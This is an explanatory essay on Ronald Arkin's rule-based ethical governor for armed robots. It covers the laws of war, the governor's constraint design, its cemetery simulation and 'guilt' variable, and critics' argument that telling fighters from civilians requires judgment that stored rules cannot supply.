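# Rule-based ethical governors for lethal robots and the objection that they presuppose judgment

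## What must a reader know about the laws of war and armed robots?

An ethical governor is software that checks an armed robot's proposed lethal actions against stored rules and blocks any that fail. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed it between 2007 and 2009. He took its rules from the laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, which are the treaty and customary law on how wars may be fought. Critics argue that nobody can apply this law just by checking conditions, because applying it takes judgment, which a machine that only follows rules lacks. To assess this objection, a reader must know what the law requires of someone about to fire.

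### Weapons that select their own targets

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) places weapons on a scale of human involvement. A weapon with a person "in the loop", such as an ordinary pistol, does nothing until the person acts. With a person "on the loop", the machine makes some decisions while someone supervises and can step in. An "out of the loop" weapon finds and attacks targets by itself after someone has switched it on. The US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome are out of the loop, since they shoot down incoming missiles and rockets faster than any supervisor could follow. A sentry gun that shoots at anything moving inside a marked area is also out of the loop, which shows that a weapon needs very little intelligence to count as autonomous.

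The war between Russia and Ukraine best shows what fielded weapons now do. Both armies use drones that recognise targets, navigate and guide themselves with AI, McAuliffe (2026) reports in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, but fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield. The Kyiv Independent describes a typical arrangement in which a pilot picks a target on the video feed and the drone keeps flying at it after jamming has cut the connection. Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, according to Small Wars Journal. Russia has probably gone further. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, judge that it has likely used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat, and has kept deploying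 it despite civilian casualties. They partly base this on the fact that the V2Us Ukraine intercepted had no components for operator control. A drone flying to preloaded coordinates could also lack those components, so the claim depends more on reports that V2Us choose targets independently in flight.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the US military's definition of an autonomous weapon is still tied to the device that does the damage and should extend to the software that selects targets and directs force. This matters for a governor because it checks an attack shortly before it happens, and other software may have chosen the target much earlier. Governments have not settled the question either. In November 2026, 128 states agreed to spend two years drafting an international instrument on these weapons. The Brussels Times, in *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026),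 described the agreement as well short of the binding ban that many of those states wanted.

### What the law requires

The main written source for the rules on attacks is *Additional Protocol I*, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. The United States signed it but never ratified it. American forces still accept its two central principles, distinction and proportionality, as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

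Distinction, which Arkin and many engineers call discrimination, is the duty to attack only fighters and military objects. Article 48 requires each side to tell civilians from combatants "at all times", and to separate civilian objects from military ones in the same way. A civilian is, roughly, anyone who does not belong to the armed forces of a party to the conflict. Under Article 51, civilians lose their protection only "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". If there is doubt whether someone is a civilian, Article 50 requires the attacker to treat that person as one. Article 52 sets a similar presumption for houses, schools and places of worship that might be in military use.

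The law also protects fighters who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. Article 41 applies the term to anyone who has been captured, who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", or who cannot defend himself because of wounds or sickness. The protection lasts only while the person abstains from hostile acts and does not try to escape. It also covers people whom an attacker "should" have recognised as *hors de combat* in the circumstances, so a soldier who failed to notice raised hands may still have broken the law. Hospitals and other medical units have special protection, which they can lose if someone uses them to commit acts harmful to the enemy. Article 53 prohibits hostile acts against monuments, works of art and places of worship that form part of a people's cultural or spiritual heritage.

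An attack on a legitimate target can be lawful even if it will foreseeably kill civilians, but the proportionality rule limits how many. Article 51 prohibits an attack if the civilian harm it may be expected to cause would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts. An attacker who reasonably expected a building to be empty has not broken the rule if a family turns out to be inside, while one who expected a massacre for a trivial gain has broken it even if everyone survives. The treaty does not specify how much military advantage would justify a given number of civilian deaths.

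Military necessity is an older idea. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, traces it through the jurists Hugo Grotius and Emerich de Vattel to the Lieber Code, the instructions that Francis Lieber drafted for the Union armies in the American Civil War at Abraham Lincoln's request. In the Code, military necessity permits soldiers to kill armed enemies and cause unavoidable incidental harm, but it rules out cruelty, meaning suffering inflicted for its own sake or for revenge. In modern law, a commander can invoke military necessity to depart from a rule only where the rule provides for that, as Article 54 does for a state that destroys crops or water supplies on territory it controls while defending itself against invasion.

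The last set of rules, on precautions in attack, is in Article 57 and covers what an attacker must do before and during an attack to comply with the other rules. Those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods to avoid, or at least minimise, civilian harm, and give civilians effective warning "unless circumstances do not permit". If it becomes apparent during the attack that the target is not military, or that the harm would be excessive, someone must cancel or suspend it. Where several targets would yield a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. Queguiner, in the International Review of the Red Cross, treats Article 57 as the primary source for these duties and notes that they extend only to what is feasible.

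Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when its troops may or must use force in a given operation. They cannot permit what the law forbids, but they are often stricter than the law. A commander who wants to keep the goodwill of a district's residents may order troops to hold fire until someone shoots at them, or to get approval from headquarters for any strike near houses, even where the law would allow an immediate attack. Rules of engagement can also require soldiers to fire, which the principles above never do. Arkin's governor uses both orders that restrict fire and orders that require it.

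### A patrol and an armed man

Suppose a patrol is watching a house on the edge of a village at dusk. A man with a rifle is standing by the door. A lamp is on inside, and an old mosque stands at the end of the lane. The patrol can shoot the man, call in a drone strike on the house, or keep watching.

The patrol can look up some of what it needs to know. It can measure the distance from the house to the mosque on a map, and check a list to see whether the mosque is a protected site. Its orders specify whether the village lies inside the area where it may fire, and whether it needs approval first. The missile's blast radius is in a manual. A computer could check all of this quickly, and would probably forget less of it than a tired sergeant.

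Other questions, such as whether the man belongs to the enemy's forces or how many people are in the house, have factual answers that the patrol doesn't know. A better sensor or a longer wait might settle them. Until then the rule about doubt applies, but it is harder to apply mechanically than it looks, because anyone watching a stranger with a rifle at dusk has some doubt, and Article 50 doesn't specify how much is enough.

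Other questions stay open even when all the facts are known. Suppose the patrol learns that the man is a farmer who has agreed to stand guard for the night while his cousin, an enemy fighter, sleeps indoors. The patrol must still decide whether the farmer is taking "a direct part in hostilities". Suppose there are also three children in the house. Whether their deaths would be "excessive" depends on how much it matters to kill the cousin tonight, and knowing the number of children does not answer that. The patrol could physically wait until the cousin leaves in the morning, but waiting exposes the soldiers to discovery, and how much risk they must accept for the children's sake is part of what "feasible" means here. "Reasonable" calls for the same kind of judgment. Article 57 requires each side to take "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea and in the air, and lawyers use the word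 more widely when they ask whether a reasonable commander with the same information would have attacked.

These difficulties differ in kind. If a robot cannot see through the wall of the house, a better sensor might fix the problem. The farmer on guard is a harder case for Arkin, since no sensor can detect whether standing at a door with a rifle counts as direct participation. Someone could write a further rule to settle the farmer's case, but the dispute is about whether such rules could ever fully capture the law, or whether each one leaves new cases that require judgment.

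### Arkin's project and the objection to it

Arkin's work began with a grant from the US Department of Defense, sponsored by the Army Research Office. Georgia Tech's *Robot Ethics Proposal Funded By DoD* (2006) announced the grant of $290,000 over three years for a proposal to give armed robots an "artificial conscience". Arkin hoped to produce robots that would "perhaps act more humanely than humans do under highly stressful conditions". The announcement cited Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American soldiers abused detainees, as evidence of how humans act under such stress. Arkin also wanted the system to warn commanders about the ethical consequences of their tactics, and to build accountability into the machine from the beginning.

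*An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), the project's final report to the Army, describes six stages of design work. Three were on paper: the philosophical and legal groundwork, the mathematics, and the architecture of the robot's control software. The other three produced prototypes. One was the governor that critics discuss, a real program that Arkin's team tested on a simulated fixed-wing drone. Another advised operators before a mission about their responsibility for deploying the robot, and the third was a computational model of guilt that changed the robot's behaviour. Arkin's 2007 technical report, whose conclusion the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008), called the project's first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision".

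The project's other half was an online survey of soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and members of the public. Respondents found robots less acceptable the further control moved away from a person. Acceptance fell more between a robot that extends a soldier's reach and an autonomous robot than between a human soldier and the robot that extends his or her reach. More than half, 56%, disagreed that an autonomous robot should take human life. The sample was not representative of the public, since the typical respondent was a young Western man with a positive attitude to robots and only 11% were women. If anything, this makes the 56% more striking. The figure doesn't show why they disagreed. Some may have expected robots to shoot the wrong people, while others may have thought that no robot should shoot people at all.

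The objection to the governor has the same ambiguity. In its general form, it holds that the laws of war are not codifiable, meaning that nobody can write them out as rules that give the right answer when a machine applies them mechanically. On this view, applying the laws takes judgment, the ability to see which rule a case falls under and what matters in it when no further rule settles the question. A governor therefore either lacks the judgment it needs or relies on that of the people who set it up.

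Some people conclude from this that a rule-based machine will get cases wrong. This accuracy objection is a claim about results, so evidence could in principle refute it. It also has to compare the machine with human soldiers, because Arkin never promised a flawless robot. Georgia Tech's *The Military Wants To Teach Robots Right From Wrong* (2014) quotes a passage from his 2007 work in which he denied that an unmanned system could be perfectly ethical in battle but said he was convinced that it could behave more ethically than human soldiers can. The example of the farmer on guard is therefore not enough to refute him. A critic also needs some reason to think that soldiers would handle that case better, and that the difference would outweigh any advantage the machine has from never being frightened or vengeful.

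The authority objection is that a person must make the decision to kill, even if a machine would decide correctly. Test results can't settle it, because someone who holds it can accept that the machine would score perfectly. Saxon defends a limited version because he thinks handing important value-based reasoning to machines damages human dignity. He wants people to decide wherever humanity and military necessity conflict, but he exempts close-quarters combat, where soldiers already act more or less by instinct. On that view, the patrol outside the house needs a human decision because there is time to weigh the children against the cousin, but running into the cousin in a stairwell might not require one.

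## How does the ethical governor decide whether a robot may fire?

Other software in the robot picks a target and proposes an attack, which Arkin's governor then allows or blocks.

### A filter between the controller and the weapons

The robots that Arkin had in mind use a hybrid architecture, in which a slower, deliberative part plans the mission and a fast, reactive part, the behavioral controller, turns sensor readings into immediate actions such as following a road, avoiding a tree or attacking a tank. The controller's commands normally go straight to the actuators, the motors and release mechanisms that move the robot and fire its weapons. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) describes the governor as a "bolt-on component" between the architecture and the actuators. Arkin's team deliberately made it a bottleneck so that every lethal command would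 get a second check. The governor needs little from the planning software, so an engineer could also fit it to a robot that has no planner.

The name comes from the governor that James Watt fitted to his steam engines. As the engine speeds up, two spinning weighted arms swing outward and close the steam valve, which slows the engine. Arkin treats the behavioral controller as an engine that produces behaviour, and the governor keeps that behaviour within ethical bounds. The comparison, which the philosopher Andreas Matthias later disputed, makes the software's task look easier than it is. Watt's arms respond directly to the engine's speed, but the robot's governor has to determine whether a shot is lawful from a list of statements about the scene, some of which may be false.

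Arkin and colleagues also give the idea a mathematical form. They write P for the set of all responses the robot could make and ρ for the response it makes in a given situation. Some members of P are lethal and unethical, and these form a subset, P<sub>l-unethical</sub>. The governor has to guarantee that, for every ρ the robot carries out,

ρ ∉ P<sub>l-unethical</sub>

If the controller proposes a shot from the forbidden subset, the governor maps it onto the null response, ø, which means the robot doesn't fire. The governor may instead substitute an acceptable response. Either way, it notifies the planning software, which can look for another course of action, and shows the operator which rule the shot would have broken. The formula defines the goal but not how to identify the shots in the forbidden subset, so the governor depends entirely on its stored rules to identify them.

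### What a constraint contains

Arkin's team stored each rule as a constraint, a record with seven fields. The table lists the fields, with the entries from a constraint the team wrote to protect cultural property.

| Field | What it holds | Entry for cultural property |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition or obligation | Prohibition |
| Origin | Where the rule comes from | Laws of war |
| Active | Whether the rule applies on this mission | Active |
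| Brief description | A short label for people | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | The legal rule in words | A ban on attacking cultural property, including historic monuments and buildings dedicated to religion, art, science or charity |
| Classification | A category that sets the order of checking | None shown |
| Logical form | The condition that the program evaluates | Target identified AND target near a cultural landmark |

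Only the type, the active flag and the logical form affect whether the robot may shoot. The two descriptions help an operator understand afterwards why the governor blocked or allowed a shot. The legal rule is therefore in the record, but the program never uses it. A military lawyer who approved the full description would have approved text that has no effect on the weapon.

The prototype evaluates the logical form in propositional logic, which joins true-or-false statements with "and", "or" and "not". It can express an exception only if someone adds another statement and writes code to determine when that statement is true. Arkin and colleagues think a fairly simple logic is enough for war, because the laws of war and the rules of engagement set out "relatively clearly" what they require and forbid. They would reserve deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation and permission, for settings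 such as healthcare that call for deeper reasoning. Critics of the governor reject the premise that the rules of war are this clear. That premise is plausible for an order not to fire outside the mission area, but much less so for a ban on "excessive" harm.

The governor stores its constraints in two databases. Long-term memory holds the laws of war and the military's standing rules of engagement, which stay the same across missions and can't be changed without a special two-key permission. Short-term memory holds the rules for the current mission. All the constraints in long-term memory are prohibitions, and obligations to fire come only from mission orders. This fits the law, which restricts attacks but never requires them. It also means that a robot without mission orders could not fire at anything.

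### From sensor data to a decision

When the controller proposes a shot, a component called the evidence generator collects the robot's sensor data, the proposed action, the boundaries of the mission and any intelligence that arrives over the military's network. It turns these into short statements, such as that the target is inside a kill zone (an area where mission orders allow attacks) or that the target is close to a medical facility. The generator posts the statements on the evidence blackboard, a shared store that the other components read. It recomputes them each time the controller proposes an action, so if the target walks out of the kill zone, the statement that it is inside disappears at the next check.

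The constraint interpreter then fetches the active constraints from both memories and compares them with the blackboard. In the prototype it was a small logic program written in Lisp, and Arkin's team noted that an engineer could replace it with a more sophisticated one. The interpreter sends its result to the lethality permitter, the gate between the controller and the actuators.

The interpreter considers a shot only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, a military necessity exists and a person has accepted responsibility. It then works through these checks:

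1. If the robot has not identified the target with enough certainty, it holds fire. It can manoeuvre for a better look.
2. If any prohibition is true, it holds fire, reports the reason and replans. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, it calls friendly troops to take a prisoner.
3. If no obligation is true, it holds fire and carries on with the mission.
4. If it can find no weapon and release point that keep civilian harm within the limit for that target, it holds fire.
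5. Otherwise it fires.

The same procedure fits on one line. Let I mean that the robot has identified the target, let F₁ to Fₙ be the active prohibitions and O₁ to Oₘ the active obligations, and let H mean that the expected harm is within the limit:

fire only if I ∧ ¬F₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬Fₙ ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₘ) ∧ H

The robot may fire only if every prohibition is false and at least one obligation is true. The interpreter doesn't weigh them against each other, so a single true prohibition rules out firing no matter how many obligations are true.

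"Obligation" is a slightly misleading name for these rules. The governor only examines shots that the controller has already proposed, so an obligation that applies can't start an attack, but no attack can go ahead without one. The law has a large category of attacks that it allows but doesn't require. A patrol watching a man with a rifle outside a village house may lawfully decide that he isn't worth shooting tonight. The governor has no such category. A robot with orders to attack every enemy fighter in the zone would leave him alone only if a prohibition applied, the harm limit ruled out the shot or its controller happened not to propose it. So someone has to make the patrol's choice beforehand, for a whole class of targets at once.

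The procedure also handles missing information differently depending on the rule. The robot can't fire without a statement that it has identified the target, but a prohibition blocks a shot only if the statement that triggers it is on the blackboard. If the interpreter treats an absent statement as false, as logic programs of this kind usually do, then a mosque missing from the map gets no protection from the constraint. Article 57 requires the attacker to do everything feasible to verify that the target has no special protection. A programmer could copy that by requiring a statement that someone had checked for protected sites. The robot would then fire less often, and somebody would have to decide what counted as having checked.

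### The funeral in the cemetery

Arkin's team tested the governor in MissionLab, Georgia Tech's software for programming and simulating robots. In one scenario, a simulated drone flies a fixed route with permission to attack groups of soldiers, small convoys and tanks if they are inside one of two kill zones. The first zone contains a cemetery. Nobody expects important targets in the area, so the team set the military necessity level, a measure of how much a target matters, at 2 out of 5. They also made the controller attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to stop.

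Over the first zone, the drone identifies a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral, and the controller proposes an attack. The evidence generator posts that the target is a muster (a gathering of troops), that the drone has identified it, that it is inside the kill zone, and that it is near a cultural landmark. The interpreter checks the prohibitions first. The ban on attacks outside the mission area doesn't apply, and neither does the ban on attacking hospitals, since the only hospital is in the other zone. But both halves of the cultural-property condition are true, so the lethality permitter blocks the attack and the drone flies on. The planning software receives the name of the violated constraint to inform the human commander.

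The program stops there, without checking the obligations or estimating civilian harm, and the military necessity level makes no difference. Even if the enemy's supreme commander had been at the graveside and the team had raised the level to 5, the drone would still have flown on.

Arkin and colleagues say they modelled the scenario loosely on a real event. In 2006 an American drone photographed a large gathering of Taliban in southern Afghanistan. According to CBS News' *U.S. To Probe Leaked Photo Of Taliban*, the US military acknowledged that it had considered bombing the group and decided not to. Its forces had watched for a considerable time and concluded that the men were in a cemetery, probably burying fighters killed earlier that day. NBC News, which published the photograph, reported that Army officers had wanted to fire missiles from a Predator drone but that their rules of engagement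 barred attacks on cemeteries. The military gave no reason, saying only that it had decided not to strike "at that specific location and time".

The simulated drone held fire, as the Americans did, but whether this counts in the governor's favour depends on why the Americans held back. If NBC was right, a rule stopped them, and the governor reproduced their reasoning fairly well. Even then, their rule came from their orders, whereas Arkin's team recorded the origin of its constraint as the laws of war. But perhaps a commander thought about relatives who might be among the mourners, the anger that bombing a funeral would cause, and the chance of catching the same men on the road an hour later. In that case, the governor reached the same decision without taking any of this into account, and its decision about the next funeral might differ from the commander's. The simulated drone also had an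 absolute ban on attacking such sites, whereas defense officials refused to promise that they could always avoid them, CBS News reported, because militants often take cover there.

### How the stored condition differs from the law

The drone's ban is also stricter than the law it is supposed to represent. The full description in the constraint closely follows Article 27 of the 1907 Hague Regulations on land warfare but omits two qualifications. Article 27 requires attackers to spare such buildings only "as far as possible", and only if nobody is using them for military purposes at the time. Article 53 of Additional Protocol I is firmer, but it covers only sites that form part of a people's heritage, and it leaves in place a 1954 convention on cultural property that lets an army waive a site's protection where military necessity imperatively requires it.

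A more basic difference is that the law protects a building from attack, while the constraint protects any identified target near the building, even from a shot that could not damage the building. An enemy sniper in a minaret would be safe from this robot while he stayed there, although the law may allow soldiers to shoot back at him. An enemy who worked out the rule could protect his trucks by parking them beside monuments.

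The team's hospital constraint, which takes its wording from Article 18 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, also leaves out the exception in Article 19. Under that article, a hospital used to harm the enemy can lose its protection after a warning.

The word "near" is an addition too. No article on cultural property specifies a distance within which soldiers may not fire at an enemy, so someone on the team had to choose one. Someone also had to decide what counts as a landmark. The simulated map treats the cemetery as a cultural landmark, although a cemetery isn't a building and an ordinary village graveyard would probably not qualify as the heritage of a people. An inspector could not find either choice by reading the constraints in the robot's memory, because the logical form contains only the statement that the target is near a landmark. The distance and the list of landmarks are in the software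 and map data that produce that statement.

A small change to that hidden number can change what a decision depends on. Suppose a robot replaces the patrol outside the house, and the old mosque stands 150 metres down the lane. If the programmer set the distance at 200 metres, the robot holds fire because of the mosque, and the children asleep in the house play no part in the decision. At 100 metres, the prohibition does not apply, and the children's lives depend on the remaining checks.

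Arkin has a good reply to much of this. A soldier who holds fire near every old building breaks no law, so a governor could comply with the law without reproducing it, provided that it erred only on the side of caution. The reply works for the sniper in the minaret, because the robot holds fire, though it still depends on somebody's judgment about how much caution to build in. It doesn't work for a shrine that nobody put on the list. The part of the program that chooses a weapon also rejects release points where the blast would damage a protected building, but only if the robot knows the building is protected. Armies would also have a reason to loosen a rule that enemies had learned to exploit, and once they start adding exceptions for military use, they have to define military use.

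### Ethical behavioral control and the "guilt" variable

A filter is a crude way to get good behaviour from a machine because it acts only after the robot has chosen the wrong action. Arkin's design therefore included ethical behavioral control, which would build the constraints into the controller so that it proposed only acceptable attacks, with the governor as a backstop. Arkin's final report to the Army recommends this component but does not list it among the prototypes. Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* presents it as an unsolved problem, saying that engineers still needed a way to ensure that a robot's behaviours stayed within "rigorously defined ethical boundaries". The trigger-happy controller in the cemetery scenario was a stand-in, and Arkin's team expected a deployed robot to have a more restrained one.

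The team did build the other companion, the ethical adaptor, which acts after the robot has fired. Arkin's *Moral Emotions for Robots* explains that the adaptor uses a mathematical model of guilt, borrowed from the psychologists Smits and De Boeck, to make a harmful event less likely to happen again. "Guilt" here is the name of a variable, and Arkin and colleagues add that the robot doesn't feel anything.

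Before a shot, the governor forecasts the harm to civilians. Afterwards the robot estimates the actual harm from its own sensors, reports from people on the ground and other intelligence. If the harm exceeds the forecast by more than a set margin, guilt goes up, and criticism from an operator can also raise it. The size of the increase is

guilt = a × (β − θ)

Here θ is a threshold that someone sets before the mission, and the value of a falls from 1 to 0.75 to 0.5 as the mission becomes more important. The remaining term, β, measures how bad the event was by adding up four kinds of harm, each multiplied by a weight, and including an adjustment from the operator. In the team's demonstration, each civilian casualty had a weight of 1. Civilian casualties beyond what the target's importance justified had a weight of 50, multiplied by the size of the misjudgment, and excess damage to buildings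 had a weight of 25. Any casualty on the robot's own side had an infinite weight and would have shut down its weapons at once.

In the demonstration, an unmanned helicopter on a mission of medium importance bombs an enemy unit, having forecast no harm to civilians. Troops nearby find two civilians dead, and the robot itself detects a badly damaged building. The team counts each kind of damage as a misjudgment of one step, which gives

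0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

The robot's guilt is now above the threshold for its guided bombs, so the adaptor disables them. The robot attacks its next target with Hellfire missiles and again causes more civilian casualties than it forecast. Guilt reaches its maximum of 100, and the adaptor disables all the weapons. The robot can still fly reconnaissance, but it can't fire again until someone reviews the mission or the operator overrides the adaptor. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes the responsibility advisor, which handles these overrides.

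The two deaths account for only 1.5 of the 57.75 points. The rest comes from damage that the robot had not forecast. If the governor had predicted both the deaths and the damage, and had allowed them because the target was important enough, the robot's self-assessment would have added no guilt. The variable mostly measures unforeseen harm. This makes sense in a safety device, since a machine whose forecasts keep failing shouldn't be dropping bombs. It has less to do with human guilt, because people often feel worst about harm they foresaw.

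The adaptor doesn't correct the faulty forecast either. In the demonstration, the robot also misjudges the second attack, this time with a smaller weapon. Arkin's design included a review after the mission that could add new prohibitions, but the team had not built it. Arkin and colleagues call the weights arbitrary and the demonstration a proof of concept. They argue only that a robot that can "throw down one's arms" when events go wrong is better than one that can't.

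### What the simulation tested

The governor's run over the cemetery showed that the program works as intended. It received true statements, applied the rules in the right order, blocked the attack and recorded which constraint blocked it. The record is an advantage because a commander who learns that a proximity rule blocked a strike can look at the map and dispute the decision, whereas a soldier may struggle to explain why a shot felt wrong.

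The simulation was an easy test of everything outside the program, though, because the same team wrote the rules, laid out the map, labelled the cemetery and devised the scenario. It doesn't seem to have included any wrong labels or civilian mourners. At a real funeral some mourners may be civilians, and then the statement that the target is a muster would be only partly true. The team published worked examples but no error rates and no comparison with soldiers facing the same scenes. We therefore can't tell from them whether a robot would behave better than a soldier, which was the hypothesis Arkin set out to investigate.

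Arkin and colleagues assume that the robot can identify targets accurately and measure its own uncertainty. This is the largest gap in their proposal, and they acknowledge that in most situations such abilities were "currently beyond the state-of-the-art". They expected machines to overtake people eventually, thanks to faster processing, a wider range of sensors and networks that combine many points of view. Drones in Ukraine now recognise targets with AI, which supports part of that prediction. But recognising a truck or a mosque is easier than working out whose side a man in a doorway is on.

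In his final report, Arkin told the Army that the project had met all its goals. Elsewhere he wrote that it was too early to tell whether the venture would succeed, and that the "daunting problems remaining" included translating international law into a form that machines can use and recognizing who is a combatant. The two statements are compatible because the project's goals were a survey, a design and some prototypes. But the governor can't work until both problems are solved, and critics think neither has a general solution. The cemetery constraint, for example, relies on the condition "target identified" to separate fighters from civilians, and the program receives that condition as already true or false.

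## Can telling fighters from civilians be turned into a test for a machine?

In Arkin's design, the governor receives the answer to this question from other software. For each possible target, the robot's perception system supplies a pair of values, (p, λ). The class p is a label such as combatant or noncombatant, and λ measures how certain the label is. Before the mission, someone sets a certainty threshold, τ, for each class. The governor then counts a target as an identified enemy only if

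p = combatant and λ ≥ τ

If λ is too low, the robot can gather more evidence. Arkin's team did not specify how the software would combine the evidence, though they expected the method to be probabilistic.

### How many civilians pass a strict threshold

A threshold of 0.95 sounds strict, but the protection it gives depends on how many of the people in view are fighters. Take some invented numbers. An engineer tests the perception software on footage in which half the people are fighters, and finds λ accurate: of the people who score 0.95, 95% are fighters. In this footage, 80% of the fighters and 2% of the civilians score 0.95 or higher. Raising the threshold to 0.99 cuts these figures to 40% and 0.2%. The army then sends the robot to a town of 10,000 adults, 200 of whom are fighters. If the software performs exactly as well as it did in the test, the results are:

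| Certainty threshold | Fighters who pass | Civilians who pass | Civilians as a share of those who pass | Fighters missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 160 | 196 | 55% | 40 |
| 0.99 | 80 | about 20 | about 20% | 120 |

At 0.95, most of the people whom the robot identifies as fighters are civilians. The software makes no more mistakes per civilian than it did in the test, but the town has 49 civilians for every fighter, so 2% of the civilians is more people than 80% of the fighters. The same calculation works for one person. In the test, the odds that someone was a fighter started out even, and a score of 0.95 raised them to 19 to 1. In the town they start at 1 to 49, so the same score gives

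(1/49) × 19 = 19/49

or a probability of about 28%. In a trench system where 9,800 of the 10,000 people were fighters, the 0.95 threshold would let through 7,840 fighters and only 4 civilians.

An engineer can correct for this by building the local share of fighters into λ. To be 95% certain in the town, the robot would then need evidence that scored about 0.999 in the original test. But someone has to estimate that share, which is hard in a town where nobody wears a uniform. If an intelligence officer guessed 10% when the truth was 2%, a person who barely met the corrected threshold would have a 78% chance of being a fighter, not 95%.

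Even with perfect estimates, someone would have to choose the threshold. Raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 in the town spares 176 civilians and lets another 80 fighters go, some of whom may later kill soldiers or other civilians. The law doesn't specify a number. The *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009), published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, rejects the strict standard of a criminal trial. It ties the required certainty to what an attacker can reasonably achieve, which depends on the available intelligence, the urgency of the situation and the harm that a mistake would do to the attacker's own forces or to civilians.

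A threshold fixed before the mission can't adjust to urgency. A programmer could replace it with a formula that requires less certainty when waiting is more dangerous, but would then have to specify how many mistaken killings are worth risking to stop one attack.

### What machines can now recognise

Some of the early criticism of the governor was about cameras. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, the computer scientist Noel Sharkey (2012) argued that robots lacked what they would need to comply with the principle of distinction: sensors or vision software that could separate fighters from civilians, a definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code, and common sense or battlefield awareness. He noted that British teenagers could beat surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets. He thought robots might achieve limited visual discrimination, in narrow circumstances,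 within fifty years.

The part about vision is now outdated, as the drones in Ukraine show. Kakissis (2026) reports in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that President Zelenskyy has warned AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027. Training data has grown too. The company Enabled Intelligence plans to train drone software on 500,000 hours of footage from the war, according to Hale (2026) in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage'*. To test detectors in poor conditions, Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) built separate sets of greyscale, thermal, night-vision and obscured images in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*.

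When both armies wear uniforms, recognition is much of what a machine needs to tell fighters from civilians. The philosopher Nathan Wood (2025) argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that attacking tanks, jets or bunkers mostly requires recognising objects, and that machines can already match clothing to an enemy uniform. Machines still make mistakes, such as taking a tractor for a tank, but better sensors and more data should reduce these errors, and an army can measure them before deploying the machine.

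A high score on a target-recognition test, however, doesn't necessarily show that a machine can tell fighters from civilians. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) evaluated publicly available detectors on military footage using only two classes, "person" and "vehicle". The vehicle class combined cars and buses with tanks and military trucks because the researchers wanted to evaluate software trained on civilian data. This is a sensible way to test whether a detector can find people and vehicles, but a detector could get a perfect score without telling a bus from a tank or a soldier from anyone else.

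How well a machine tells civilians from threats also depends on the quality of its model. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) put language models in command of a team of drones defending a perimeter. In its published examples, a low-cost model treated civilian camera drones as urgent threats and assigned defenders to them. A model close to the best available classified the same drones as civilian and recommended leaving them alone. So an army can buy better recognition, at least of objects, but may not get it if it fits thousands of cheap drones with cheap models.

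### What makes a civilian a target

A weapon can recognise an object correctly and still fail to detect the facts that determine whether attacking it is legal. Sharkey's example is the Israeli Harpy, which flies around until it detects a radar signal, checks whether the radar is friendly, and dives on it if not. The Harpy can't distinguish a radar at an anti-aircraft station from one on the roof of a school. The problem is worse with people, because a civilian's legal status can change with what he is doing and why.

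Under the ICRC's guidance, a civilian becomes a lawful target only by taking a direct part in hostilities, which requires a specific act that meets all three of these criteria. The examples are the ICRC's.

| Criterion | What the act must do | Meets the criterion | Doesn't meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of harm | Be likely to harm a side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects protected from attack | Clearing mines that the enemy laid | Refusing to serve as a lookout |
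| Direct causation | Be likely to cause that harm in one step, or be an integral part of a specific operation that does | Driving ammunition to an active firing position | Driving ammunition from a factory to a port |
| Belligerent nexus | Be designed to support one side by harming the other | Blocking a road so that insurgents can get away | Blocking a road while fleeing |

In the last two rows, the acts on either side of the line can look identical from the air. They differ in where a truck full of shells is going, or in what a crowd on a road is there to do.

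Other cases depend on facts about the attacker. Experts at the meetings behind the guidance discussed a woman who shielded two fighters with her billowing robe while they shot from behind her. A civilian who does this may be a physical obstacle to infantry, and so may be participating directly, but she keeps her protection if the attacker is using artillery, because the shells would hit the fighters anyway. The experts could not agree on when voluntary human shields lose their protection, and they also disagreed about people who build improvised bombs. The ICRC treats planting a bomb as direct participation and assembling one in a workshop as too remote, but some experts thought assembly could count in certain circumstances.

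A test would also have to determine when participation begins and ends. A civilian who joins one attack regains protection once he has put his weapon away and gone back to other activities, a rule known as the "revolving door". A member of an organised armed group whose continuing role is to fight can be attacked at any time, even while asleep. The ICRC argues that if such members regained protection between attacks, their groups would have a reason to operate as farmers by day and fighters by night. Whether someone is on his way to or from an attack depends on factors that "cannot be comprehensively described in abstract terms".

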